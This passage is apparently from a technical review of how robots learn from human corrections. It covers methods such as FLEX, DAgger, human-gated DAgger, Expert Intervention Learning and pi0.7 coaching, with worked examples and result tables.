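The researchers tested FLEX in seven scenarios on a nine-by-nine grid, each with a different combination of faults in the starting list. In the kitchen scenario, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot was meant to learn to avoid all sources of heat, including a kettle, and to ignore the fridge. A score of 1 means the best possible route and 0 means the worst.

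| Edits the list needed | FLEX | Adds features only | Starts with a long list and removes features | One open-ended request to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalize and remove | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
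| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

When the list of features needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99, the remove-only method 0.83, and the add-only method 0.69. All four methods used the same language model, GPT-4o, so breaking the job into separate questions made a large difference. A single open-ended request gave erratic results.

In 105 separate trials of each edit, GPT-4o made errors 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalizing and 3.8% when removing. If those errors were independent, about one in six corrections that used all three edits would contain at least one error. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors.

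### Corrections that build on one another

Owners correct their robots more than once, and each correction acts on whatever the previous ones left behind. The FLEX researchers simulated this with a robot arm and sequences of five corrections. The coffee sequence went like this:

1. The owner sees only a bowl on the table and, wrongly thinking it matters, says "Go near the bowl." The robot adds a useless feature.
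2. A laptop appears, and she tells the robot not to spill on it.
3. The bowl is now next to the laptop, so the robot's two features pull it in opposite directions. She tells it to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone lies next to the laptop. A robot that avoids only the laptop also misses the phone, so she sees nothing wrong and praises it.
5. Somebody has taken the laptop away. That robot now carries the coffee over the phone, and she has to correct it again.

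At the fourth stage, a robot with the wrong feature behaves exactly like one with the right feature. The same problem arose with the detours that happened to avoid a laptop, and her praise may reinforce a rule that is too narrow. FLEX largely avoided this problem because it generalized early. Across this sequence and two others, about keeping a lit candle away from flammable things and a bowling ball away from fragile ones, it learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept using it. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they picked up irrelevant features or kept rules that fitted only one arrangement of objects.

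Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then corrected a simulated arm by typing remarks in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both rival methods for understanding what they wanted, and also rated it above the add-only method for performing the task and leaving other behaviour alone. FLEX also scored higher on ease of use and collaboration, but not significantly.

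The researchers kept people away from the physical arm because some rival methods made it move erratically. They later combined the typed remarks with expert demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the right reward by the end of each sequence. But nobody has yet corrected a physical robot running FLEX and watched it respond.

FLEX also ignores remarks about degree. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it finds that the laptop is already on the list and relies on demonstrations for the rest. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining a remark with a push. A language model marks the features that the remark is about, proposes a change to each weight and rates its confidence in that change. The robot then takes a weighted average of the changes suggested by the push and the remark, giving the remark more weight when the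 confidence is higher. The push therefore counts for more when the remark is a vague "Stay away!" than when it is "Stay away from the cones". In simulated driving and arm tasks, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using pushes alone or combining the two by simple rules. QuickLAP adjusts the weights on existing features, so it complements FLEX.

### Giving a takeover a reason

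A VLA has no list of features to edit. The usual way to correct one is to retrain it on recordings of people taking over from the robot, but it may learn what to do only in situations close to the recorded ones. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a separate rule that influences which of the VLA's movements the robot carries out.

When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, drives it out of trouble, hands back control and describes the cause in words. She might write "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate." A model that handles both images and text picks out the relevant objects, and the system tracks them as sets of points in three dimensions. The model then writes a cost with three parts:

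cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, such as while the robot is putting the mug down, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, such as how far the mug tilts. The task term keeps the robot from avoiding the fault by not doing the task, and λ sets the weight of this term.

The system checks this cost against the recording of the takeover. On average, gate × correction must be higher just before the person stepped in than while she was driving, and than after she handed back control, if the recording continues that long. It must also exceed a trigger level at least once before she stepped in. If the cost fails, the model revises it, up to a fixed number of times. The system keeps the last version even if it still fails.

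When the cost passes the trigger level during use, the VLA generates several short movements, the system predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

On three tasks with a real arm, this achieved average task progress of 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, using three to six corrections per task. The tests included new object positions and new scenes, but the lead over the unmodified VLA was not statistically significant for new positions in a familiar scene. In a simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, the robot succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a VLA retrained on at least as many takeovers.

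The researchers also built a rule from a single correction about hitting the machine's steam handle. They then deliberately drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided the collision every time.

Another result shows that the corrections provided information that a model couldn't infer from general knowledge. A rival method, in which a model wrote a reward from the task description alone, steered the robot poorly and failed to prevent problems such as collisions.

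The rules can describe where things are, but not how hard the gripper squeezes or whether a cup is hot. The robot also chooses from a limited set of movements, so a rule won't help if none of those movements would.

### The common reason and the owner's reason

To generalize from a correction, a robot needs to know the reason for it, and the same correction can have several possible reasons. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot might learn "avoid laptops" when she meant "keep liquids away from things that water can damage." The system asks a language model to compare her demonstrations with the robot's default paths and state what she was trying to do. It then uses that reason to decide which new objects to treat like those in the demonstrations. In four simulated tasks with more than 50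 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name.

A person's reason for choosing an object determines which other objects belong with it. Amin and colleagues describe a person who packs a paintbrush. If she is packing art supplies, modelling clay belongs in the bag too. If she is packing painting supplies, an easel belongs there but the clay doesn't. A language model that picks the more common reason will be right for most people but consistently wrong for the rest.

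Suppose the owner pushes the coffee away from her laptop because the robot's arm is blocking her view of the screen. If the robot infers that she wants liquids kept away from electronics, it will take a needless detour around a calculator when it carries coffee, and it will still block her view of a book when it carries a dry sponge.

How likely this is depends on how much she says. If she says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", she names the harm, so the robot can be fairly confident in extending the correction to a phone. "Keep away from the laptop" doesn't name the harm, and a silent push reveals even less. Some generalizing is still worthwhile when the robot is unsure. With the numbers from the earlier coffee example, an unnecessary detour around her phone loses half a point, while a detour she wanted gains 2.5 points. The robot should therefore avoid the phone if there is more than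 a one-in-six chance that she cares about it. But the robot has to keep track of that chance to make this calculation, and FLEX settles on one list of features without recording how uncertain the reason was.

The experiments with FLEX couldn't reveal much about this risk. To compare people fairly, the researchers chose the preferences in advance and showed participants the path the robot should take. Nearly everyone shares all three preferences, which were to keep coffee away from electronics, flames away from paper and heavy balls away from glass. The language model's prediction about people in general was therefore also correct for each participant. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or go against common sense, which are the preferences an owner most needs to teach.

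The labels FLEX receives also limit it. In the simulated arm tasks, the laptop was labeled "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and FLEX may generalize only along labels like these. It can't form the category "things I'm looking at" or "things that belonged to my father". The model could also remove a feature that still matters. If the owner once asked the robot to carry cups low because a raised arm makes her nervous, a later remark about the laptop could lead the model to delete height as irrelevant. It is given her earlier corrections, which should make this less likely.

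Bahety and colleagues reduce the guesswork by asking the person for her reason and testing the resulting rule against what she did. But the test is fairly easy to pass. The trigger level is the lowest score the rule produced in the moments before the takeovers while its gate was open, so a rule whose gate opens at all will nearly always exceed that level at some point. The comparison between before and after is more demanding, but a takeover usually changes several things at once. If the person moved the mug away from the coffee machine and also drove more slowly than the robot, a rule about speed could pass as easily as a rule about distance. More takeovers for the same reason help, because one rule has to fit them all. The researchers note that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the system has found the intended reason.

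The robot may sometimes do better to take a plain description at face value than to look for a further reason, as in Sumers and colleagues' mushroom experiment. For example, an owner who says "I only mind about the laptop" has already told the robot how far to generalize.

A robot that is unsure of the owner's reason could also ask her. FLEX gives its features readable names, so a robot could say "I'll keep drinks away from all your electronics" and she could reply "No, you were just blocking my screen." FLEX currently makes its edits without checking them with her.

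## Steering a robot in mid-task by speech or pointing

Many corrections give the robot no evidence of what its owner prefers in general. Suppose the coffee robot reaches for a mug, its gripper is about to close just beside the handle, and its owner says "a bit to the left." Her remark applies only to the next second or two, so the robot should move its gripper and not conclude that she likes things on the left.

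### Changing what the joystick does

One approach is to share the driving between the person and the robot. Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, start from a problem familiar to people who control a robot arm from a wheelchair. A joystick has two axes, but a gripper can move in three directions and rotate in three more. Their system, LILAC, uses speech to decide what the two axes do:

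gripper movement = B × joystick position

B is a grid of 12 numbers that turns two joystick readings into six gripper movements. A small neural network keeps recalculating B from the positions of the arm and the objects, and from the last thing the person said.

Suppose a user controlling a robot with a joystick says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf." Pushing the stick down now brings the gripper to the book. At the shelf, the book is slightly crooked, and neither axis of the joystick will straighten it. She says "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the stick left now tilts the gripper. When the book is level, she presses a button to cancel the correction. She uses speech to choose the direction of the correction and the joystick to control its size, which is hard to put into words.

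A robot can follow "towards the blue marker" only if it knows where the marker is, but "to the left" means the same thing in any scene. LILAC uses the language model GPT-3 to identify which corrections depend on the scene, and its network ignores the scene for the rest. One recorded example of "to the left" is then enough, whatever is on the table. This helped LILAC learn five desk tasks from 50 demonstrations and less than two hours of recorded corrections.

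Twelve people compared LILAC with the same kind of shared control without corrections, and with a robot that worked alone after one instruction. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead was statistically significant for grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task. All three systems learned from the same small set of recordings, which put the robot that worked alone at a disadvantage, since such robots usually need far more.

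Some participants overused the corrections and did most of the task one axis at a time. "Rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous, because people sometimes meant the direction as seen from their own side of the table. LILAC also processes each remark without the earlier ones, so it can't interpret "no, the other way." The person has to keep steering, because the arm stops if she lets go of the stick.

### Replacing the robot's next instruction

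Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, wanted a robot that works alone and needs fewer remarks as time goes on. It has two neural networks. The high-level network looks at recent camera images and chooses a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag." The low-level network turns that instruction and the current images into movements of two arms. A spoken correction takes effect between the two:

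1. The person says "stop", then something like "move a bit to the left."
2. Her words temporarily replace the high-level network's instruction, and the low-level network acts on them at once.
3. The system saves her words with the camera images, starting two seconds before she spoke to allow for her reaction time.
4. The researchers later retrain the high-level network on these remarks together with the original data. The low-level network stays the same.

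After retraining, the high-level network can give a similar correction itself when the cameras show a similar scene.

A spoken correction works only if the low-level network can already follow it. To train the network, operators named each skill aloud and then performed it by teleoperation. The data for one task contained about 1,200 different instructions. Operators also pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary step and another for a correction, so that the researchers could delete the moments just before each correction. Otherwise the robot might have learned to make the mistake first and then fix it.

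The three tasks were packing three objects into a small plastic bag, scooping ingredients for trail mix, and wiping sweets off a plate. Shi and colleagues measured success at several stages of each task:

| Task | Success at the final stage, working alone | Gain from live remarks, in percentage points across stages | Gain after retraining, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 0% | 25–50 | 20–45 |
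| Making trail mix | 20% | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 60% | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Each test had only 20 trials, so a single trial shifts the result by five percentage points and small differences mean little. But the robot that had never packed all three objects now did so without help at least a fifth of the time. It had begun generating its own instructions, such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt or "wiggle" when something caught on the bag. The operators who gave the remarks had no background in robotics research, but operators had also recorded the training data, so they probably knew better than a new owner would which phrases work.

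Live remarks raised success only a little more than retraining did, and still left many failures. Shi and colleagues conclude that the low-level network had become the main limit, since telling a robot to move left doesn't help if it can't do so accurately.

The high-level network learns what people say in a given scene, but not why they say it. This is fine for "open the gripper wider" but riskier for "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag", one of the remarks the system is meant to handle. The network's only input is camera images, so if the researchers retrain it on that remark, it cannot detect that the next bag is for someone who hates chocolate.

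### Choosing among movements the policy already knows

Speech is an awkward way to pick out one of two identical bowls. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at MIT and NVIDIA, 2024) describes how a person can instead click on an object in the robot's camera view, sketch a path or nudge the arm, and the robot adjusts without retraining.

The method relies on the randomness in many modern policies. A diffusion policy starts with a random jumble of positions and removes the noise step by step until a smooth movement remains. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, perhaps one towards the left bowl and another towards the right. In the simplest version of steering, the robot generates a batch of movements and carries out the one nearest to the correction. If she clicks on a place, the robot picks the path with the smallest average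 distance to it. If she sketches a path, the robot compares each movement with the sketch point by point. If she nudges the robot, her movement instead replaces the start of the path, and the policy fills in the rest.

Choosing from a batch is safe in that every candidate is a movement the policy would make anyway. But a click, like the rules that Bahety and colleagues derive from takeovers, has no effect if none of the candidates is right. The robot can instead pull the path towards the click while it removes the noise. This can produce a movement that wasn't in the batch, but that movement may not work.

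Wang and colleagues measured both effects in a simulation in which a person sketched which of four blocks the robot should move next:

| Method | Robot goes for the intended block | Movement succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest of a batch | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pull towards the sketch throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Pull during the first half only | 83% | 84% | 67% |

The early steps determine the broad shape of the movement, including which block the robot goes to, and the later ones determine the details. If the pull stops halfway, the person chooses the block and the policy determines how the robot picks it up.

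The researchers' preferred method still pulls the path toward the click, but repeats the adjustment several times at each noise level. Repeating it is roughly like multiplying two scores instead of adding them. Suppose one path scores 0.05 for plausibility under the policy and 0.95 for closeness to the click, while another scores 0.5 and 0.4. Adding favours the first path, 1.0 to 0.9, although the robot probably can't carry it out, while multiplying favours the second, 0.2 to about 0.05.

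### Exact obedience and reliable movement

Wang and colleagues then tried steering a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, where it could put a bowl in a microwave or a sink. A person watched the arm begin one action and tried to switch it to another.

| Type of steering | Robot does what the person intended | Movement succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, with the ordinary pull | 37% | 82% | 32% |
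| Click, with repeated adjustment | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Nudge that replaces part of the path | 89% | 37% | 30% |

The robot followed nudges most faithfully, but when nudged it completed the intended task less often than when nobody steered it. The nudges caused distribution shift by moving the gripper into positions from which the policy often couldn't continue. Losey and colleagues' arm avoided this by replanning its path after each push.

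In an MIT News article republished by Quality Digest in 2025, Wang calls a physical nudge the most direct way to show intent, because a click on a flat image loses some information. The kitchen results are consistent with this, but they suggest that a robot with a learned policy shouldn't copy the nudge exactly. It might do better to treat the nudge as a hint about where to go, as it does with a click. The kitchen experiment didn't test nudges used this way, and the researchers had not yet run a formal user study.

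They also said that their sampling required a lot of computation, and later researchers have tried to make steering faster and extend it to other policies. In *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that most steering methods react slowly because they work on whole chunks of movement, and they derive a form of guidance for real-time control. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) covers VLAs that, like RT-2, output movements as strings of numbers. The system inserts numbers derived from the user's input, and the VLA completes the string.

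*RoboPrompt* (2026) makes the trade-off adjustable. A separate module turns a small amount of human input into a rough draft of the movement, and the policy refines it. A setting controls how far the policy may depart from the draft, so an owner could keep it close when she knows exactly what she wants and let it depart further when she is only pointing.

A robot can also choose among its own movements without a person. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), a model that handles images and text draws the expected path once, at the start of the task. The robot then generates five candidate movements at a time and checks them against that path. The check takes less than a millisecond, and the robot runs at 15 steps a second. The check can filter out erratic movements, but if the model misunderstood the instruction,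 the robot will check its movements against the wrong path.

### Which failures one sentence can fix

Choosing among a policy's own movements doesn't help when all of them are wrong in the same way. If someone moves a robot's base a few centimetres, for example, every grasp the policy generates may fall short. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) add a correction directly to the VLA's output without changing its weights. They first worked out which failures such a correction could repair.

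They took two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both fine-tuned on 40 simulated tasks, and ran them on 90 others. One person then labelled each instruction that a model had failed at least once:

| Type of failure | Share for OpenVLA-OFT | Share for π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Takes "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row |
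| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Picks up a can when asked for the milk |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | Reaches for the right object but stops short |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | Completes the first step and abandons the second |

Kwon and colleagues' method corrects only execution misalignment, in which the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far, too little or too weakly. A person watches a video of the failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the direction, size and time window. "More" becomes 50–80% of the largest step the controller allows. The system adds this movement to the vision-language-action (VLA) model's own actions, ramping it up from zero and back down within the window. The VLA then finishes the task by itself.

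In tests of this method on a real arm whose base had been moved, success at picking up and placing a familiar object rose from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, it rose from 2 to 24. Each sentence took 40–80 seconds to write and was used for ten trials. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a sentence, because it never completed more than one step.

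In simulation, one retry with the correction recovered 65 of 139 failures on the familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on the unfamiliar ones. These figures are somewhat generous. The researchers used the correction only after a failure and didn't test how often a plain retry would have worked. In normal use, a robot can't know beforehand that it is about to fail, so it has to apply the correction every time and may spoil attempts that would have succeeded:

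change in success rate = p × (share of failures fixed) − (1 − p) × (share of successes broken)

Without the correction, the robot failed in 9 of 50 attempts to put a mug in a microwave, a failure rate (p) of 18%. The correction fixed 5 of the failures but turned 8 of the successes into failures, so using it every time would have lowered the success rate from 82% to 76%. Applying a correction every time is worthwhile only if the robot makes nearly the same mistake each time, as it did after the move.

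The correction also isn't tied to any object in the scene. An owner could use it to make the arm carry coffee around her laptop, but the arm would take the same detour at the same moment even after she had moved the laptop. The correction fixes poor skill but teaches the robot nothing about her goals.

This kind of correction can't fix the other failures, but speech might. A policy that follows remarks well could act on "No, the other bowl," which is also one sentence. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained to follow corrections can change the target or the plan.

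They also asked GPT-5 mini to watch the failures and write the corrections. It fixed none of them in up to ten attempts each. They suggest that people contribute a sense of how large the miss was and when it happened, but a test of a small model with a simple prompt is weak evidence for that. They cite separate tests of a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which understood tasks well when it controlled a robot but still misjudged heights, angles and timing.

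### Coaching a robot through a new task

When a robot lacks a plan, a person can tell it what to do one step at a time. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) call this coaching in *π0.7*, which describes a VLA of the same name from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. The VLA's training data pairs movements with the overall task and often with the current step, so a person can name the next step while the robot is working.

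Coaching needs a policy that gives more weight to a person's instructions than to the behaviour it learned in training. To test this, the researchers told the robot to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of what its training data showed. π0.7 followed these instructions far better than the company's earlier models. The drawback is that it will also throw away plates if someone tells it to.

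The best-known test was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot scored a point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. In its announcement, also titled *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence reports that the robot completed only part of the task, after a few false starts, when it had just the overall instruction. It did much better when a person gave it steps such as "open the air fryer". The earlier models scored very poorly even with coaching, because they couldn't follow the steps.

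Success depends heavily on how well a person coaches the robot. In a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reposted, Lucy Shi, who also led the work on *Yell At Your Robot*, describes an early air-fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. Ai and colleagues report a range of 60–80% across unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. When a robot fails, its owner may not be able to tell whether it lacks the skill or her instructions were badly worded.

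The coach's words then become training data, much as they did for Shi and colleagues' robot. The researchers fine-tune a copy of π0.7 to predict the coach's next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far. This copy then gives the original its instructions. On five tasks, the robot did about as well without a live coach as with one, and nobody had to teleoperate it through those tasks. It learns a whole procedure from the coach, whereas Shi and colleagues' robot mostly learned how to recover from mistakes.

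π0.7 can also work from generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which improved coached performance further. A new instruction triggers a new picture, which takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end processors. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, so this isn't a substitute for a stop button.

### How new the air-fryer task was

Physical Intelligence presents the air fryer task as evidence that π0.7 can combine skills in new ways. The company hadn't collected any examples of the task. When it searched the training data, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and footage from DROID, a public dataset. It describes these as quite different from what its robot did.

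The Decoder, a technology news site, disagrees in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. In the DROID footage, a robot arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to doing the same with a sweet potato. The model may have been relying on a similar example more than producing a new combination.

Ai and colleagues concede that they can't tell which tasks are truly new in a dataset this large, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has seen. They argue that generalization consists of remixing, and that the practical benefit is the same either way.

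Whichever side is right, the coaching clearly added something, because the uncoached robot had learned from the same footage and didn't finish. But if the coached robot succeeded because its training data already contained nearly every movement, the same half-hour of careful explanation may achieve much less for an owner whose appliance no robot in the data has ever opened.

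## Learning a policy from human takeovers

Coaching works only when a robot can already make the movements its coach asks for. If it can't, a person can take over the controls and guide the robot through them, and engineers can train the policy on the recording. Takeovers are useful training data because they start where the robot has gone wrong, and demonstrations rarely cover those situations.

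### How a small drift grows

Suppose the owner has guided the coffee arm from the counter to her seat 50 times, and behaviour cloning has trained a policy on the recordings. Each time, the cup stayed within a couple of centimetres of the same path. Then a joint sticks, and the arm ends up five centimetres to the left of that path. The recordings don't show what to do from there, so the policy's next movement is little better than a guess. A bad guess takes the arm further off course, where the recordings are even less help.

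This is distribution shift, which the robot causes itself because its actions help determine which situations it meets next. Another 50 good demonstrations would add little, since none of them would show how to recover.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) illustrates the problem with two video games. In a kart-racing game, a policy learned to steer from a person's laps around a track with no barriers. The kart kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy that copied the expert never learned what to do right next to an obstacle and often got stuck there.

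Suppose a policy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. Over T steps, the policy's errors can increase the total penalty by up to εT². One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps each error can affect.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100, which means that every step could be bad. The actual number depends on what happens after an error:

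| What happens after an error | Expected bad steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The robot is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| It stays wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first | about 29 |
| It never gets back | about 37 |
| It never gets back, and it always makes its error at the first step | 100 |

The last robot makes one error in 100 steps, so its average error rate is the same as the others'. A robot that errs at random at that rate and never recovers will take, on average, about 0.5 bad steps in a 10-step task and about 2 in a 20-step task. Doubling the length of a short task therefore roughly quadruples the expected number of bad steps.

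### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the robot itself gets into. They call the algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning trains a first policy.
2. The robot runs this policy and records every situation it reaches, including those off the path.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action she would have taken.
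4. The computer adds the labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the engineers keep whichever policy does best in a separate test.

In step 2, the expert can also control a randomly chosen share of the time steps, which shrinks each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with useless situations, such as hundreds of images of Mario stuck against the same wall.

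For DAgger, the limit on the added cost is uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, uTε is 1 if she can correct the error in one step, and 5 if correcting it takes five. If she can't undo the error, u can be as large as T, so uTε can return to 100. DAgger therefore helps a robot that has drifted five centimetres off course, but it offers no such guarantee for one that has spilled coffee into a keyboard.

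The comparison with behaviour cloning slightly favours DAgger, because ε now measures errors in the situations the robot gets into. These are messier than the expert's, so a 1% error rate may be harder to reach. The proof also requires more rounds for longer tasks, and it assumes that the training problem has a single best solution, which is generally not true for neural networks.

In the kart game, DAgger worked well without a neural network. With one lap of new data per round, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. A policy trained with an earlier method by two of DAgger's developers still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

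### Letting the person decide when to drive

DAgger's third step is demanding for a person, because one lap of the kart track produces about 1,000 situations to label. In the Mario game, the expert was a planning program, so fatigue was not a problem.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that labelling also makes people drive worse. A person steering a car expects it to respond, so if the robot is driving and only records what she does, she can't adjust. If control switches at random between her and the robot, the car seems to respond late. People who sense that they have lost some control tend to overcorrect, as pilots do when their corrections make an aircraft rock. The recorded labels then no longer show how she normally drives. It is also risky to let a half-trained policy drive a real car while she labels its mistakes.

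Kelly and colleagues' version, human-gated DAgger, lets the person choose when to take over. The robot drives itself until she thinks it is in danger. She then drives it back to safety without interruption and hands back control. The computer adds only her actions during the takeover to the training data and retrains the policy after each round.

The researchers tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a simulated two-lane road. All three methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions, then had five more rounds of up to 2,000 actions each. In the road test, the behaviour-cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. Ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated version did neither. The test included too little driving to rule out chance as the reason for these differences. In simulation,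 human-gated DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. Ordinary DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the person had control less often, and the researchers suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled her labels.

Takeovers can also help identify when a robot's policy is unreliable. Kelly and colleagues built the policy from several neural networks and measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to set a warning threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations above this threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

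### Learning from silence

Human-gated DAgger discards everything the robot did while the person was only watching. Suppose the coffee arm keeps swinging over the laptop, and its owner keeps taking over to move it away. The policy can learn to copy her correction perfectly and still swing over the laptop every time, because nothing in its training data marks that swing as a mistake. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small mathematical example in which this happens.

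Their method, which they introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), also learns from the moments when the person does nothing. It assumes that she has some idea of what is good enough, leaves the robot alone while it meets that standard and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. A fixed level B separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones. Each recording puts three constraints on Q:

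- While she stays silent, the robot's actions are good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last moments before a takeover, they are bad: Q(s, a) > B.
- During the takeover, her action a is better than any alternative a′: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′).

Training adjusts Q to break these constraints as little as possible. If B = 0 and Q is −0.2 for the arm's movement just before its owner steps in, Q breaks the second constraint by 0.2. If Q is 0.1 for her first movement and −0.2 for carrying straight on, it breaks the third constraint by 0.3. Training therefore raises Q for heading towards the laptop and lowers it for her detour.

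The first two constraints don't use her driving at all, so a robot could learn from somebody who only presses a stop button. Spencer and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and a suitable form of Q, such a robot gets close to the best policy it can represent for avoiding the stops.

The full method was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. At each step, the car chose from 64 short movements, using features such as its distance from the nearest obstacle. Every method started with one demonstration.

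| Method | Moments of human driving before the car stopped crashing | All recorded moments | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | still crashing after 1,680 | still crashing after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

With Expert Intervention Learning, the car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human driving. Human-gated DAgger needed less, but its car wove from side to side because most of its data showed a person swerving out of trouble. Expert Intervention Learning also learned from the periods when the person didn't take over, which gave it examples of ordinary smooth driving. In simulation, it needed the least human driving of all the methods.

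### When nobody is watching

The lack of a takeover is evidence that the robot is doing well enough only if the person would have stepped in otherwise. If the owner is reading her phone while the arm carries coffee over her laptop, Expert Intervention Learning treats the route as good enough. Human-gated DAgger would only miss a chance to learn, because it doesn't train on stretches without a takeover.

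The noisily rational model shows how much this matters. In the earlier example, a robot that started at even odds and saw its owner do nothing lowered its probability that she cared about the laptop to 14%. If she did nothing on a second trip, the probability would fall below 3%. But if the robot allows for a 50% chance that she isn't looking, the probability that she does nothing is 0.56 if she cares and 0.87 if she doesn't, so the first trip lowers the robot's estimate only to 39%. A robot that could tell whether she was watching would do better still, because it could ignore her inaction when she was looking away.

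Two of Spencer and colleagues' simulations come close to testing a distracted person. In one, they varied how bad the driving had to get before a simulated expert took over. The best results came from an expert who was neither too patient nor too quick to step in. An expert who was too patient gave the car almost nothing to learn from, while one who was too quick kept it from making instructive mistakes and had to do more of the driving.

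In the other simulation, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it took over inconsistently. With both Expert Intervention Learning and human-gated DAgger, the car learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The researchers suggest that a novice supervisor might have a similar effect. They concede that their method still requires the supervisor to stay alert, which is hard to do for hours beside a robot that rarely fails.

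### Learning on the job

A robot in daily use produces far more recordings of its own behaviour than of takeovers. If engineers train a policy on everything equally, the takeovers hardly count, and the policy also copies the mistakes that led to them. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, deals with this by weighting the data. It sorts every recorded action into one of four classes:

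- Demonstrations keep their natural share of the training data.
- Takeovers make up half of it, however rare they were.
- The 15 robot actions before each takeover get no weight. They last about two seconds, which is how long the operator took to react.
- The robot's other actions fill the remaining share.

Each action's weight is the share its class should have, divided by the share that class actually has. Suppose 20% of the recorded actions are demonstrations, 10% are takeovers, 5% come just before a takeover and 65% are other robot actions. Each takeover action then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, each demonstration action gets 1, and each of the other robot actions gets about 0.46.

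Spencer and colleagues also single out the 15 steps before a takeover, but use them as examples of what to avoid. Sirius only deletes these steps, because behaviour cloning cannot learn from bad examples.

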